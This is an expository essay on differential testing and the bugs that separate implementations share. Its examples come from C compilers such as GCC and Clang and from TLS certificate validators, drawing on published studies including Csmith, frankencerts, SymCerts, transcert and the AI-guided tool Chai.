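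To find examples, Cuoq used a program that multiplied random pairs of numbers both ways and printed each pair for which the results differed. A rough calculation suggests that this should happen about once in 4,000 pairs, so the program should have printed many examples almost immediately. When he compiled it with GCC, it printed none. He first suspected his own arithmetic, then compiled the program with Clang as a check and again got no examples.

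The machine code showed that both compilers had treated the two products as always equal and had reduced the test to comparing a register with itself. A differential tester would have discarded the program because the two outputs matched. Cuoq found the error only because he knew enough about floating-point arithmetic to expect a different result.

This is weaker evidence of a shared mistake than it first appears. Cuoq's copy of GCC came from Apple, and its version message also named LLVM. Apple had apparently combined GCC's front end with LLVM's back end, so both compilers' errors may have come from a single bug in shared code. Cuoq acknowledged this possibility but hoped it was wrong, because it would spoil the anecdote.

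Yang and colleagues said only that *unrelated* compilers did not share errors, and in practice it can be hard to check whether compilers are unrelated. Any vendor that builds its compiler on LLVM inherits LLVM's optimiser and its bugs. If two such compilers gave the same result, a tester who counted product names would think that two separate implementations had agreed. Adding an LLVM-based compiler to the comparison may still expose errors in the vendor's own code, but it provides no independent check on the borrowed parts.

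*Volatiles Are Miscompiled, and What to Do about It* (Eide and Regehr, 2008) describes a small function that GCC's version for one microcontroller compiled incorrectly. Most compilers based on the 3.x series of GCC made a similar mistake.

### Volatile variables

That function used C's `volatile` keyword, which tells the compiler to keep every read and write of a variable, often because the variable refers to a hardware register. A watchdog timer, for example, restarts a device unless the software regularly signals that it is still running. On some hardware, the software might do this by reading the timer's register and writing the same value back, with the statement `WATCHDOG = WATCHDOG`. An optimiser can delete such a statement for an ordinary variable because it has no effect. The faulty compilers deleted it for a volatile variable too, so the device would keep restarting.

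Regehr and Eide tested 13 compilers and found that each mishandled volatile variables in at least one program. Regehr recalls in *Volatile Bugs, Three Years Later* that he learned of the problem when a student interrupted a lecture to say that a compiler's output on a slide was wrong. Regehr assumed that he had made a copying error, but the compiler was at fault.

Those 13 compilers did not all make the same mistake, and several of them shared code. A later case involved GCC and Clang, which have separate origins. In *Volatile Structs Are Broken*, a post from around 2010, Regehr tried a similar statement on a volatile *struct*, a variable that groups several values together. He tested eleven releases of GCC, two of Clang and the latest development version of each. All of them deleted the read and the write, while Intel's compiler kept both.

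LLVM-GCC, a compiler that combined GCC's front end with LLVM, also compiled the code correctly. Since LLVM-GCC and Clang used the same LLVM code for optimisation, Clang's mistake was probably in its own front end. The two bugs are therefore unlikely to have a common origin, and GCC and Clang seem to have produced the same wrong code independently.

A reader objected that this was not a bug, because the standard lets each compiler define what counts as an access to a volatile variable. Regehr replied that every reasonable compiler counts both reads and writes as accesses. LLVM's developers evidently agreed, since they fixed the problem within three hours of his report.

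This case is consistent with the group's later finding about unrelated compilers, because Csmith's checksum cannot reveal this kind of bug. Writing a variable's own value back to it leaves the value unchanged, so the checksum is the same whether the compiler keeps the statement or deletes it. The Csmith paper sets volatile accesses aside in a footnote. To find such bugs, Eide had needed a separate tool that counted a running program's accesses to its volatile variables.

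Regehr's *How to Write a C/C++ Compiler That Respects Volatile* gives a plausible reason why different teams keep getting volatile wrong. He explains that developers must remember to add a special check for volatile variables to every optimisation, and that a single omission can break the guarantee. The developers of every compiler therefore have many chances to make the same mistake.

### Pointers made from integers

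The clearest example of a shared miscompilation is a short C program in *Reconciling High-Level Optimizations and Low-Level Code in LLVM* (Lee, Hur, Regehr and colleagues, 2018). The optimisers in GCC and LLVM both miscompile it, with the same wrong output.

The program converts memory addresses to integers and back, which C allows. It has three variables, x, y and a, of which x and a start at 0. In outline, it does the following:

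```
p = address of x
q = address just after the end of y
n = (p is different from q)
if n:   a = 100 and p = q
if n:   a = 100 and p = address of y
store 15 at address p
print a and x
```

The correct output depends on where the compiler places the variables. If x comes directly after y in memory, p and q are equal and n is false. The program skips both `if` lines, stores 15 in x, and must print a = 0 and x = 15. If x is anywhere else, n is true. The program then sets a to 100, stores 15 in y, and must print a = 100 and x = 0. GCC 7 and Clang 5 both produced programs that printed a = 0 and x = 0, which is wrong for every layout.

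An optimiser can produce this result through steps that each look harmless. After the first `if` line, p equals q whether or not n was true, so the optimiser may use q in place of p. After the second `if` line, p is therefore either q, which came from the address of y, or that address itself. Compilers assume that a pointer obtained from one variable cannot reach a different variable, because many useful optimisations depend on this. The optimiser therefore treats the store of 15 at p as unable to affect x, and the compiled program prints the old value, 0.

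Both compilers wrongly replaced an address with another that was numerically equal. The original p came from x and could validly be used to change it, but q could not. Compiler researchers call a pointer's origin its *provenance*. Lee and colleagues traced the fault in both compilers to "insufficiently conservative treatment of a pointer derived from an integer." Hur also posted to GCC's bug tracker a related program that printed 0 instead of the correct answer, 15.

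This case suggests that compilers can share bugs even when their intermediate representations differ. GCC and LLVM have different representations, but according to Lee and colleagues, the developers of both had specified the rules for memory only informally. Both groups also had the same incentive to get those rules wrong, because the error is difficult to correct without giving up worthwhile optimisations.

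Csmith could not have found this bug because the language permits two outputs for this program, and Csmith's first requirement is that a test have only one. Comparing GCC with Clang would not have revealed it either. Lee and colleagues recognised the error by working out which outputs the language allows. The wrong output appears only with some memory layouts, but a tester who does not see it at first can often produce it by swapping the declarations of x and y.

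The two compilers do not handle all such pointers alike. In *What's the difference between an integer and a pointer?*, Regehr describes a program that guesses the address of one variable by subtracting 96 from the address of another, then stores 7 at the guessed address. The guess was correct on his machine, but the program output the variable's new value, 7, only when compiled with Clang; with GCC, it output the old value, 3. Differential testing would detect this discrepancy, but the standard specifies so little about pointers made from integers that it may not determine which compiler is wrong.

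In another case, it is still debatable whether the compilers shared a bug or were both correct. In *C Puzzle*, Regehr stored 0 in a short integer, stored 1 in a longer integer that occupied the same memory, and read the short one back. GCC and Clang both produced programs that printed 1 at a low level of optimisation and 0 at a higher one. Regehr saw the discrepancy because he compared each compiler with itself at different optimisation levels; comparing the two compilers at the same level would have shown no difference.

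Two analysis tools, KCC and Frama-C, accepted the program as well defined, which would mean both compilers had a bug. But several readers argued that the program broke C's rules about accessing memory through pointers of different types, in which case any output was allowed. Frama-C's acceptance was weak evidence because, according to its manual, it did not yet check those rules. Another reader thought the compilers and the tools were all behaving reasonably and the standard contradicted itself.

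### Undefined programs that nobody noticed

Agreement between compilers can also conceal a faulty test. Some bugs in Csmith, a program of about 40,000 lines, made it generate programs with undefined behaviour. Neither agreement nor disagreement on such a program is evidence of whether the compilers are correct.

Cuoq, Monate and colleagues found these faults when they used Csmith to test Frama-C, as described in *Testing static analyzers with randomly generated programs*. Frama-C is a *static analyser*, which normally examines a program without running it and works out what values its variables might take. The team adapted it to follow a program's execution exactly and predict the checksum, which they could compare with the compiled program's output. They found and fixed 50 bugs in Frama-C. To their surprise, Frama-C also flagged some of the test programs.

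Regehr reports in *Randomly Testing a Static Analyzer* that five bugs in Csmith had caused it to generate programs that were not well-defined, which it guarantees against. Some of these programs used pointers to variables that no longer existed, and others changed the same memory location twice without a defined order.

The most obscure fault involved the promotion rule from the split vote. Csmith could generate a statement that added 1 to a 31-bit unsigned bit-field already holding its largest value, 2,147,483,647. Because an `int` can hold every value of a 31-bit unsigned field, the compiler must convert the number to a signed `int` before adding. That number is also the largest an `int` can hold, so the addition overflows, which is undefined for signed integers. The addition would have been legal with a 32-bit field, which would have remained unsigned, or with a 30-bit field, whose result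 would have fitted in an `int`.

By that time, Csmith had helped find more than 400 compiler bugs, and nobody had noticed the faults in Csmith itself. Regehr explained this by saying that compilers are "pretty weak at exploiting undefined behaviors". Cuoq (2012), in *Why do signed overflows so often do what programmers expect?*, objected to the word "weak". A compiler looks for the shortest or fastest instructions that give correct results whenever the behaviour is defined. For addition, this is usually the processor's ordinary add instruction, which wraps round to a negative number on overflow. Different compilers choose that instruction for the same reason, so they usually agree even where the standard does not define the behaviour.

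The compilers agreed here because of how processors are designed, and their agreement did little harm. The undefined programs wasted some computing time, but the group checked each suspected compiler bug by hand before reporting it. *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (Cuoq, 2011) notes that the developers corrected the faults in Csmith 2.1.0. Comparing the compilers' outputs would never have revealed these faults as long as the outputs matched. Frama-C revealed them because it checked whether each operation was legal, which compilers mostly do not do.

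Cuoq also found that a correct tool can be outvoted. *How to waste a Friday evening* (2011) describes a Csmith program for which Frama-C and GCC gave different results in 32-bit mode. Cuoq then tried Clang, which agreed with GCC, and he spent the evening looking for a bug in Frama-C. Frama-C was correct, and GCC had miscompiled the program. GCC's wrong result happened to equal the correct result for a 64-bit machine, which Clang produced because Cuoq had forgotten the option that switches it to 32-bit mode.

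## What did differential testing of TLS certificate validators miss?

Two C compilers with unrelated bugs hardly ever produce the same wrong checksum, because the checksum has billions of possible values. But certificate validators, the programs that confirm a website's identity when a browser connects to it, can only accept or reject a certificate. Any two that are wrong about the same certificate therefore agree, even if their bugs are unrelated.

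One team compared eight validators in 2014. In 2017, another team examined the same versions of three of them by a different method. The second team's results show some of what the comparison missed and some of its errors.

### What a validator has to check

A website proves its identity with a *certificate*, a file that links its name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a *certificate authority* signs the file to vouch for that link. Browsers trust a limited list of *root* authorities, but a root can authorise an intermediate authority, which can authorise others in turn. Their certificates form a *certificate chain* from a trusted root, through any intermediate authorities, to the website's own certificate, the *leaf*. A validator must check that each certificate is signed by the authority above it and is within its validity dates, and that the leaf names the right website. It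 must also enforce restrictions that authorities write into certificates. The *key usage* field, for example, may allow a key to sign software but not to identify a server. The *path length* field limits how many intermediate authorities may appear below the one whose certificate contains it.

These rules come mainly from the internet standard RFC 5280, which is ambiguous in places. A validator that wrongly accepts a chain may let an attacker impersonate a bank, and one that wrongly rejects a chain blocks users from a genuine site.

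### Eight million artificial certificates

Every library that implements TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, needs a certificate validator. Testing one is hard because random bytes almost never form a readable certificate, and because someone has to decide which certificates the library should accept. The test suites of six popular libraries contained between 9 and 64 certificates each. In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014), Brubaker, Jana and colleagues solved the first problem by assembling certificates from parts of real ones, and used differential testing to avoid the second.

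The team scanned the internet and collected 243,246 certificates. Their generator built each *frankencert* by copying most fields from the collection, each from a randomly chosen certificate. It added up to ten *extensions*, which are optional fields such as key usage, and gave rare values the same chance of appearing as common ones. It also gave each frankencert a new key and a correct signature, so that the libraries could follow the chain and reach its unusual parts. A chain contained up to three frankencerts below a root that the team had set every library to trust.

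They ran 8,127,600 frankencerts through eight libraries: OpenSSL, NSS, GnuTLS, PolarSSL, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle. The team dropped a ninth, cryptlib, after finding that it did not verify chains at all. Whenever the libraries disagreed about a certificate, a script filed it under the combination of codes they returned. For example, if one library accepted a certificate with code 0 and two others rejected it with errors 34 and 1, it went into the bucket 0-34-1. The team counted each of the 208 resulting buckets as a discrepancy. One fault could produce many buckets, because other features of the certificate changed how the libraries responded. The team read the source code of the disagreeing libraries and traced the discrepancies to 15 root causes.

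Differential testing did not flag a certificate that every library wrongly accepted. Brubaker and colleagues acknowledged that a mistake common to all the implementations "will not manifest as a discrepancy." Their results include something close to an example. They tested certificates with 512-bit RSA keys because they already knew that attackers could break keys that short. All eight libraries accepted the certificates, and of the browsers they tried, only Opera gave a warning. Accepting such keys may not violate the certificate standard, but it is a serious weakness that comparing the libraries would not have revealed.

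Frankencerts also missed bugs that affected only one library. GnuTLS treated certain errors in reading a certificate as success, which let an attacker impersonate a server. Frankencerts missed this bug because only a malformed certificate could trigger it, and the generator made only well-formed ones.

### How many libraries made each error

Brubaker and colleagues list how each library handled 16 kinds of invalid or unusual certificate. For five of them, they either considered the difference harmless or did not clearly identify a wrong answer. These are the other 11, as they reported them:

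| Feature of the chain | Libraries with the wrong answer | Wrong, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate authority uses the obsolete version 2 format | MatrixSSL | 1 |
| More intermediate authorities than the path length allows | MatrixSSL | 1 |
| Certificate not yet valid | PolarSSL | 1 |
| Intermediate authority uses the obsolete version 1 format | GnuTLS, MatrixSSL | 2 |
| Certificate expired in its own time zone | PolarSSL, MatrixSSL | 2 |
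| Authority not allowed to vouch for this website | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL | 3 |
| Authority's key not allowed to sign certificates | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL | 3 |
| Unknown extension marked "critical", which requires rejection | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL | 3 |
| Key usage of the leaf does not allow TLS | PolarSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL | 4 |
| Extended key usage of the leaf does not allow identifying a server | PolarSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL | 4 |
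| Leaf is itself an authority's certificate, which the path length permits | OpenSSL, PolarSSL, CyaSSL, NSS, OpenJDK, Bouncy Castle | 6 |

In eight of the 11 cases, at least two libraries gave the same wrong answer, a much worse record than Yang and colleagues reported for C compilers. This is partly because a validator can only accept or reject a certificate, so any two that are wrong about it agree. Most of the shared errors are also omissions. Omitting a check has the same effect in every library, whereas faulty versions of it can differ. If two developers both forget to check key usage, their programs will agree on every certificate that only this check would reject.

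OpenSSL, NSS, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle answered correctly in the first ten cases, so adding any one of them to a comparison would have exposed the other libraries' errors. A tester who had only GnuTLS, CyaSSL and MatrixSSL would have missed five of the errors, because all three libraries made them. Adding PolarSSL would have revealed three of these five, but not the two concerning the leaf certificate's permitted uses. In the last case in the table, only GnuTLS applied the rule correctly. MatrixSSL also gave the right answer, but only because it ignored path lengths.

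A vote among all eight libraries on the leaf's key usage ends in a four–four tie. Smaller votes are no more reliable. Of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight libraries, four include only faulty ones, so the fault goes undetected. In 24, two faulty libraries outvote a correct one, and in another 24 the vote correctly identifies the faulty library. The remaining four contain no faulty library. Brubaker and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the source code and the standard to decide which libraries were wrong, but they needed a disagreement between libraries to know where to look.

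GnuTLS once handled that tied case correctly. Its developers removed their key usage checks after other programmers, whose certificates had incorrect key usage fields, reported the rejections as bugs. They needed GnuTLS to remain compatible with several other libraries that did not check the field. McKeeman had hoped that the losers of a vote would either fix their bugs or prove the majority wrong. Here the developers of a correct library adopted the error, and each library that adopts an error makes it harder for later comparisons to detect.

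### Two bugs behind one answer

GnuTLS and MatrixSSL both accepted version 1 certificates for intermediate authorities. The version 1 format has no field that shows whether the owner is an authority, so a validator must reject an intermediate certificate in this format unless it can confirm by other means that the owner is one. Otherwise, anyone who holds an ordinary version 1 certificate for a website can issue false certificates for any other site.

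MatrixSSL and GnuTLS made this error for different reasons. MatrixSSL skipped the check on authorities for every certificate older than version 3. The GnuTLS developers meant to accept version 1 certificates only as roots, which users choose to trust. Their code switched off one setting to enforce this, but the function that examined the certificates read a different one.

The faults overlap only in part, so a tester could have found both by comparing just these two libraries. MatrixSSL also accepted version 2 certificates, while GnuTLS rejected them because its faulty exception covered only version 1. A version 2 certificate would therefore have exposed the bug in MatrixSSL, and once its developers had fixed it, a version 1 certificate would have exposed the one in GnuTLS. The real certificates the team collected would not have helped, because they included no version 2 certificates and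 no chains with a version 1 intermediate authority.

### The path-length case

The table row with the most wrong answers, six out of eight, is also the least reliable. It concerns a path length of zero, which forbids a certificate authority (CA) to create further intermediate authorities. The standard does not count the last certificate in the chain toward this limit, so a CA with a path length of zero may still issue a leaf certificate, even one marked as a CA certificate.

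When Brubaker and colleagues tested such chains, only GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted them. The team concluded that the other six libraries misinterpreted the rule and allowed no authority's certificate of any kind after a path length of zero. If so, six of the eight libraries misread the standard in the same way, and a majority vote would have marked the only correct implementation of the rule as faulty.

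In *SymCerts*, Chau, Chowdhury and colleagues (2017) later analysed the code of the same versions of CyaSSL and PolarSSL. CyaSSL never used the path length to decide whether to accept a chain. PolarSSL used it only when it appeared on the trusted root, and did not check whether the leaf was an authority's certificate. Neither library could therefore have rejected the chains for the reason Brubaker and colleagues gave. Chau and colleagues confirmed their result for CyaSSL by testing the library with actual certificates. They suspect that other faults in those frankencerts caused the rejections.

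Two libraries can reject the same certificate for different reasons, which is likely when a generator combines random parts. A validator usually stops at the first problem it finds, and most of the libraries returned only one error code. If a certificate has an incorrect date and a forbidden path length, one library may reject it for the date and another for the path length, and the tester sees two libraries that agree.

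The misattribution affects more than one row of the table. CyaSSL and PolarSSL also appeared to reject chains with too many intermediate authorities, so MatrixSSL seemed to be the only library at fault. But they could not have been enforcing the path length there either, so three libraries shared that bug. Chau and colleagues also found that PolarSSL did not check whether an authority's key could sign certificates. That raises the number of libraries with this error from three to four and turns a vote that favoured the correct answer into another tie.

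Other faults in the test certificates had therefore made two libraries appear to share a misreading, and had hidden omissions that they did share. Brubaker and colleagues may still be right about OpenSSL, NSS, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle, which the later team did not examine. If so, a chain with no other faults would have split the eight libraries four to four. Three of the four that accepted it would have been right only because they did not enforce the rule.

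### Searching the code for missing checks

Chau and colleagues could see why a library accepted or rejected a certificate because they used *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on placeholders instead of actual values. Suppose a validator tests whether a certificate's version is 3. An ordinary run on one certificate follows one branch, while a symbolic run follows both and records the condition "version is 3" for one and "version is not 3" for the other. Each path through the code ends with a list of these conditions, called a *path constraint*, and a result of accept or reject. Together, the constraints on the accepting paths describe the certificates that the library accepts.

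Naive symbolic execution produces far too many paths, because certificates have nested parts of variable length. The team built *SymCerts*, certificates with placeholders for some values and ordinary data for the rest. They analysed dates separately from other fields, fixed the clock, and replaced the digital signature check with a substitute that always succeeded. These simplifications made the method practical but prevented it from finding bugs in the parts they left out. To check that the simplified analysis matched the real software, they built concrete certificates from the path constraints and sent them to a program that used the library.

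The researchers mainly used a simple text search and cross-validation of pairs of libraries. In the search, they looked for a given field's placeholder in all of a library's path constraints. If the placeholder for the path length never appears, for example, that field cannot affect the library's decisions. The search requires only one library, so it could find a check missing from every library, provided the researchers know from the standard that the check should be there.

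Cross-validation is a form of differential testing. The researchers took an accepting path from one library and a rejecting path from another, and used a *constraint solver* to check whether any certificate could satisfy the conditions of both. If so, the solver supplied values for a certificate on which the two libraries disagreed. This is much more thorough than trying random certificates, but it misses invalid certificates that both libraries accept, because it only finds disagreements.

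PolarSSL's treatment of key usage shows why the team needed both methods. PolarSSL read the field and checked its format, so the placeholder appeared in the path constraints and the text search found nothing wrong. But the library never used the field to decide whether a key was suitable. Cross-validation revealed the bug because other libraries did use the field for that decision. If every library had read the field but ignored it, both methods would have missed the bug.

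The team found 48 violations of the standard in nine implementations designed for devices with little memory. The nine came from only four families of code, since some were different versions of the same library. Some of the new findings were ordinary bugs that random testing had failed to trigger. CyaSSL, for instance, rejected a certificate at the second it became valid, because the developers had treated "not later than" as "earlier than". Other libraries handled this correctly, so differential testing would have exposed the bug if a test had run at that second.

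### A shared shortcut

The versions of CyaSSL and MatrixSSL that both teams tested ignored the *extended* key usage field, which lists more specific purposes for a key. By 2015 the developers of both libraries had added a check of this field, but the checks in wolfSSL, CyaSSL's successor, and the newer MatrixSSL contained the same mistake.

Each purpose has an identifier. The identifier for server authentication is 1.3.6.1.5.5.7.3.1, which a certificate stores as eight bytes with the values 43, 6, 1, 5, 5, 7, 3 and 1. Both libraries added up the bytes and compared only the total, 71. They would also have accepted a different identifier with the last two bytes swapped, because its total is the same. An attacker could ask an authority for a certificate with an unfamiliar and apparently harmless purpose whose bytes add up to 71, then use it to impersonate a website. Developers of both libraries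 acknowledged the problem when Chau and colleagues reported it.

wolfSSL and MatrixSSL belong to different families, so this seems to be a case of two teams choosing the same shortcut. A comparison between the two would not have revealed it. Even with a correct library in the comparison, random tests would have had little chance, since only about one in seven billion strings of eight bytes adds up to 71. Frankencerts did not use random strings for this field in most cases but drew on the 83 values that the team had found in real certificates.

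A tester comparing the older versions would have seen both libraries accept a software-signing certificate for a website. After the developers added their checks, both would have rejected it, and the bug they still shared was much smaller but much harder to find.

### Three ways to misread a year

Chau and colleagues also found that several libraries misapplied the same rule to different extents. Certificates can store a year as two digits. Under RFC 5280, 50 to 99 mean 1950 to 1999, and 00 to 49 mean 2000 to 2049. MatrixSSL placed the boundary at 96 instead of 50, and tropicSSL, another small library, placed it at 90. axTLS was off by one, and a comment in its code gives the range as 1951 to 2050.

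Suppose that a tester compares these three libraries on leaf certificates with different expiry years:

| Two-digit year | Correct reading | MatrixSSL | tropicSSL | axTLS | Library that the vote singles out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1950 | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | none |
| 51 to 89 | 1900s | 2000s | 2000s | 1900s | axTLS, wrongly |
| 90 to 95 | 1900s | 2000s | 1900s | 1900s | MatrixSSL, rightly |

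This is a real counterpart to the three invented date libraries. Comparing the three cannot reveal the bug for the year 50, and for the next 39 years a majority vote would reject the only correct library's answer. Certificates that expired in the 1950s exist only in tests, so these errors matter less than the table suggests. But a certificate could have expired in 1995, and MatrixSSL would have accepted it until 2095.

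Chau and colleagues found the faults by cross-validation, because the libraries' boundaries differed.

### A bug that came with the code

PolarSSL and tropicSSL both ignored the date on which a certificate becomes valid. They shared this bug because tropicSSL is a fork of PolarSSL, so it began as a copy of PolarSSL's code. Both also ignored path lengths on intermediate authorities. Comparing the two libraries with each other would not reveal either bug, just as comparing two compilers that use the same LLVM optimiser can miss bugs in the optimiser.

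Comparing libraries that descend from the same code, as tropicSSL and PolarSSL do, can still reveal bugs if their developers have fixed different ones. tropicSSL misread a path length of zero on a trusted root as "no limit" because a programmer had left out a single character, which made the code adjust a memory address instead of the number stored there. PolarSSL's developers fixed this mistake in later versions, so comparing tropicSSL with one of those versions could expose it.

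Browsers also inherit bugs from libraries. Brubaker and colleagues found that NSS reported only the expiry when a certificate was both expired and signed by an untrusted issuer. Chrome on Linux therefore showed users only a mild expiry warning, which many people would click through. Firefox and Chrome both used a version of NSS, so counting their results as independent confirmation of NSS's would have overstated the evidence.

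### Errors in all 23 libraries

Later work found mistakes common to every library in a much larger group. *On the Unnecessary Complexity of Names in X.509* (Sun, Debnath and colleagues, 2025) examined how 23 open-source libraries in nine programming languages handle names in X.509, the standard certificate format. It found 119 deviations from the standards.

A validator links the certificates in a chain partly by checking that the issuer named in one certificate is the owner named in the certificate above it. Before comparing the names, it should convert both to a common form, for example by removing invisible control characters and differences in capitalization. None of the 23 libraries followed the prescribed procedure for this conversion. Developers had often invented their own, so the libraries sometimes disagreed, but none could serve as a correct reference.

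Hostname handling came closer to a bug shared by every library. A hostname may contain only letters, digits, hyphens and dots, but every library that Sun and colleagues tested on this rule accepted names with other characters.

Many other errors affected a majority of the libraries. For example, 18 accepted certificates in which part of a name was empty, and 16 accepted certificates that did not name an issuer. On those certificates, a majority vote would have made the stricter libraries look faulty.

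Sun and colleagues could find such errors because they took the expected answers from the standards. For their first set of tests, they wrote a script that combined correct and incorrect features of names into 2,299 certificate chains, and made another 31 tests for hostnames. They left everything else in each certificate valid so a rejection could have only one cause, which avoided the problem that had spoiled the path-length result. RFCcert and CERES are other attempts to use the text of the standard in testing.

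Earlier researchers missed these errors even though some of their methods did not depend on disagreement between validators. Chau and colleagues, for instance, shortened every name to a single byte to keep symbolic execution manageable, so they could not detect mistakes in comparing longer names. Most of the errors in matching issuers usually only waste time or block a genuine site, because a validator still has to verify the issuer's signature. Errors in checking a website's own name can be more serious because they may allow impersonation.

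### AI-guided comparison

The newest tools are far better at producing disagreements between validators. One of them, *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026), uses language models to design test inputs for cryptographic software. In its certificate tests, an AI agent starts with a valid chain and proposes a change, such as removing an identifier or altering a constraint. Ordinary software makes the change and signs the certificates, then 13 libraries check the same bytes. The agent uses the results to choose its next change, and the software later removes any changes not needed to produce the disagreement.

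Villa and colleagues count each new pattern of acceptances and rejections across the libraries as one difference. Chai found 147 patterns with 1,500 certificates, for about $50. The best earlier tool in their comparison, MLCerts, found 73 with about 500,000 certificates, at roughly ten times the cost. Chai still missed 43 of the patterns that MLCerts found, so neither tool found all the disagreements.

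One of these differences led to a critical bug in wolfSSL. While checking a leaf certificate, wolfSSL temporarily added any intermediate certificates the website supplied to its set of trusted issuers. It was supposed to remove an intermediate that did not lead to a trusted root. But the code used an optional identifier to find the certificate to remove, so a certificate without one stayed in the set, and wolfSSL could use it to validate the leaf. This let an attacker make wolfSSL accept a chain that led to no trusted root. Two other TLS libraries rejected the same chains.

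Auditing the code directly was less effective for this bug. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently audited wolfSSL without finding it. When Villa and colleagues asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to look for a flaw in wolfSSL's certificate validation, Codex never found it and Claude Code found it in only one of 30 runs. Comparing libraries can work very well when one is wrong and others are right.

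Chai still has the usual limitation of differential testing. Villa and colleagues state that it can detect an issue only if at least two implementations disagree. Thirteen libraries can produce 8,192 patterns of answers, and Chai ignores the two in which they all agree.

Bugs shared by several libraries may also get less attention. Villa and colleagues value a difference most when a few libraries accept a certificate that the rest reject, because this strongly suggests that the few are wrong. They acknowledge that an even split does not show which answer is correct. Their ranking is a sensible way to find a bug like the one in wolfSSL, but it would have given low priority to the key usage errors of 2014, which split the libraries four to four. In the path-length case, it would have drawn attention to GnuTLS, the library that applied the rule correctly.

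Villa and colleagues also found that AI searches run in parallel converged on the same few well-known attacks, because they all used the same model and the same list of past vulnerabilities. They therefore divided the possible changes into groups and let only one search work on a group at a time. This spreads the tests more widely, but the searches can all still miss a kind of fault that is not in the catalogue of changes.

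### Tests with expected answers

Developers also compare validators with shared test suites. *We build X.509 chains so you don’t have to* (2024) describes one, x509-limbo, which the security company Trail of Bits created while writing a validator for Python's cryptography library. Each test has an expected result, so a library can fail a test even if every other library gives the same answer.

Go's developers have since added the suite to their standard library tests. In the accompanying note, *crypto/internal/cryptotest*, they explain that they will fix some of the failures but have chosen to differ from the expected result in other cases, and will record their reasons. Anyone who reads the list can see where Go deviates, although this does not settle whether Go or the suite is right.

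One of the tests concerns a check that most validators omit. A certificate can use an asterisk to cover all the names under a domain. The standard forbids this for a *public suffix* such as co.uk, under which many unrelated organisations register their names, because one certificate would then cover all their websites. In Debian's copy of *test_limbo.py*, which runs the suite on Python's cryptography library, the library's developers note that validators must reject such certificates but that the check is impractical and most implementations do not attempt it. They list the feature as unsupported in their library too.

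## Why do separate implementations acquire the same bug?

Some developers knowingly skip the public suffix check, but most shared bugs are less deliberate. Separate teams can misread the same sentence of a specification, build on the same library or rely on the same tests. Each cause needs its own remedy, since correcting a misleading sentence in the specification, for example, does not fix a bug in a shared library.

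### Clear rules that programmers still get wrong

Programmers can make the same mistake even when a rule has only one reasonable reading. More than one of the launch interceptor programmers forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, calls such mistakes characteristic faults. The best evidence for them comes from programming contests, where thousands of people write a program for the same problem and many make the same mistake. In the contest data Bishop presents, most kinds of mistake appeared in 0.1% to 1% of the programs. At those rates, two programs seldom share a given mistake, but a large collection contains many pairs that do.

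Certificate validators are an example from mature software. Nie, Wan and colleagues describe the tool transcert in *Coverage-directed Differential Testing of X.509 Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. It alters real certificates, tracks which parts of a validator's code each altered certificate runs, and favours those that reach new code. In 10,000 attempts it found 71 distinct discrepancies among five libraries, about 12 times as many as frankencerts did.

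One group of test certificates contained the same extension twice, which RFC 5280 prohibits. OpenSSL, GnuTLS, MatrixSSL and NSS accepted at least some of these certificates, and only mbed TLS, the successor to PolarSSL, rejected them. A majority vote would have wrongly identified mbed TLS as the faulty library, by four to one.

The rule is clear about what a certificate may contain, but it is written as an instruction to whoever creates certificates, so the developer of a validator has to infer that the software should reject a certificate that breaks it. GnuTLS's developers told the team that a user would at least see a warning when printing such a certificate. Browsers don't print certificates before accepting them, so the warning is little help there.

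### Ambiguous rules

An ambiguous sentence in a specification produces a shared bug only if several teams choose the same unintended reading. If the teams choose different readings, their programs disagree, and a comparison reveals the problem.

Transcert led Nie and colleagues to an ambiguity in RFC 5280. The standard says that the main goal of checking a certificate chain is to verify that a public key belongs with "a subject distinguished name or a subject alternative name", two places where a certificate can name its owner. The team had generated certificates with no name in either place and found that a validator could accept them, as if the goal were to link the key to an owner, named or not. They reported the problem to the working group responsible for the standard, which replied that the document used its terms inconsistently and had confused "or" with "and/or". The group proposed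 new wording that refers to the subject's "identifier(s)".

This is good evidence that the standard was unclear, but not that the unclear sentence gave several libraries the same bug. In a closely related test, the team deleted the name that should have linked two certificates in a chain. Four of the five libraries rejected the chain, and only OpenSSL accepted it. Another section of RFC 5280 explicitly requires the issuer's name to be non-empty, so OpenSSL had broken a clear rule.

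When teams interpret an ambiguous specification differently, comparing their programs can quickly expose the ambiguity, as a case from Ethereum shows. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Several teams write programs for it, called *clients*, to one specification. *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025) describes a disagreement over a cryptographic function that takes a list of pairs of points. The function computes a value for each pair, multiplies the values, and returns 1 if the product is 1 and 0 otherwise. The specification contained this note: "If any input is the infinity point, pairing result will be 1."

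The note's author meant that a pair containing the point at infinity contributes a factor of 1, so the function can ignore it and multiply the rest. The developers of one client, Nethermind, read the note as an instruction to return 1 immediately. For a list of two pairs, one containing the point at infinity and one whose value is not 1, the correct output is 0, but Nethermind returned 1.

At first Geth looked faulty, although it was the client that followed the author's intention. The person who reported the disagreement supplied three test cases, and Nethermind passed all three while Geth passed only one. After cryptographers looked at the question, the developers decided to change Nethermind and delete the misleading sentence. Further tests confirmed that no other client had the bug.

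Ambiguities may still matter more among the bugs that survive testing. In the experiment by McAllister and colleagues, 20 separately written programs contained 61 distinct faults, seven of which occurred in similar form in several programs. Most of the seven were trivial and easy to find with ordinary tests. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification had caused both. Two faults are too few to support a general rule, but the pattern is plausible because a developer who has misunderstood a sentence in the specification will probably write tests that contain the same misunderstanding.

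When a specification is ambiguous, developers on each side can also defend their answer by pointing to the text, as happened in the split vote over C's comma operator. This helps distinguish ambiguity from a forgotten rule, since a programmer who has forgotten a clear rule usually has no such defence.

### When following the rule is the problem

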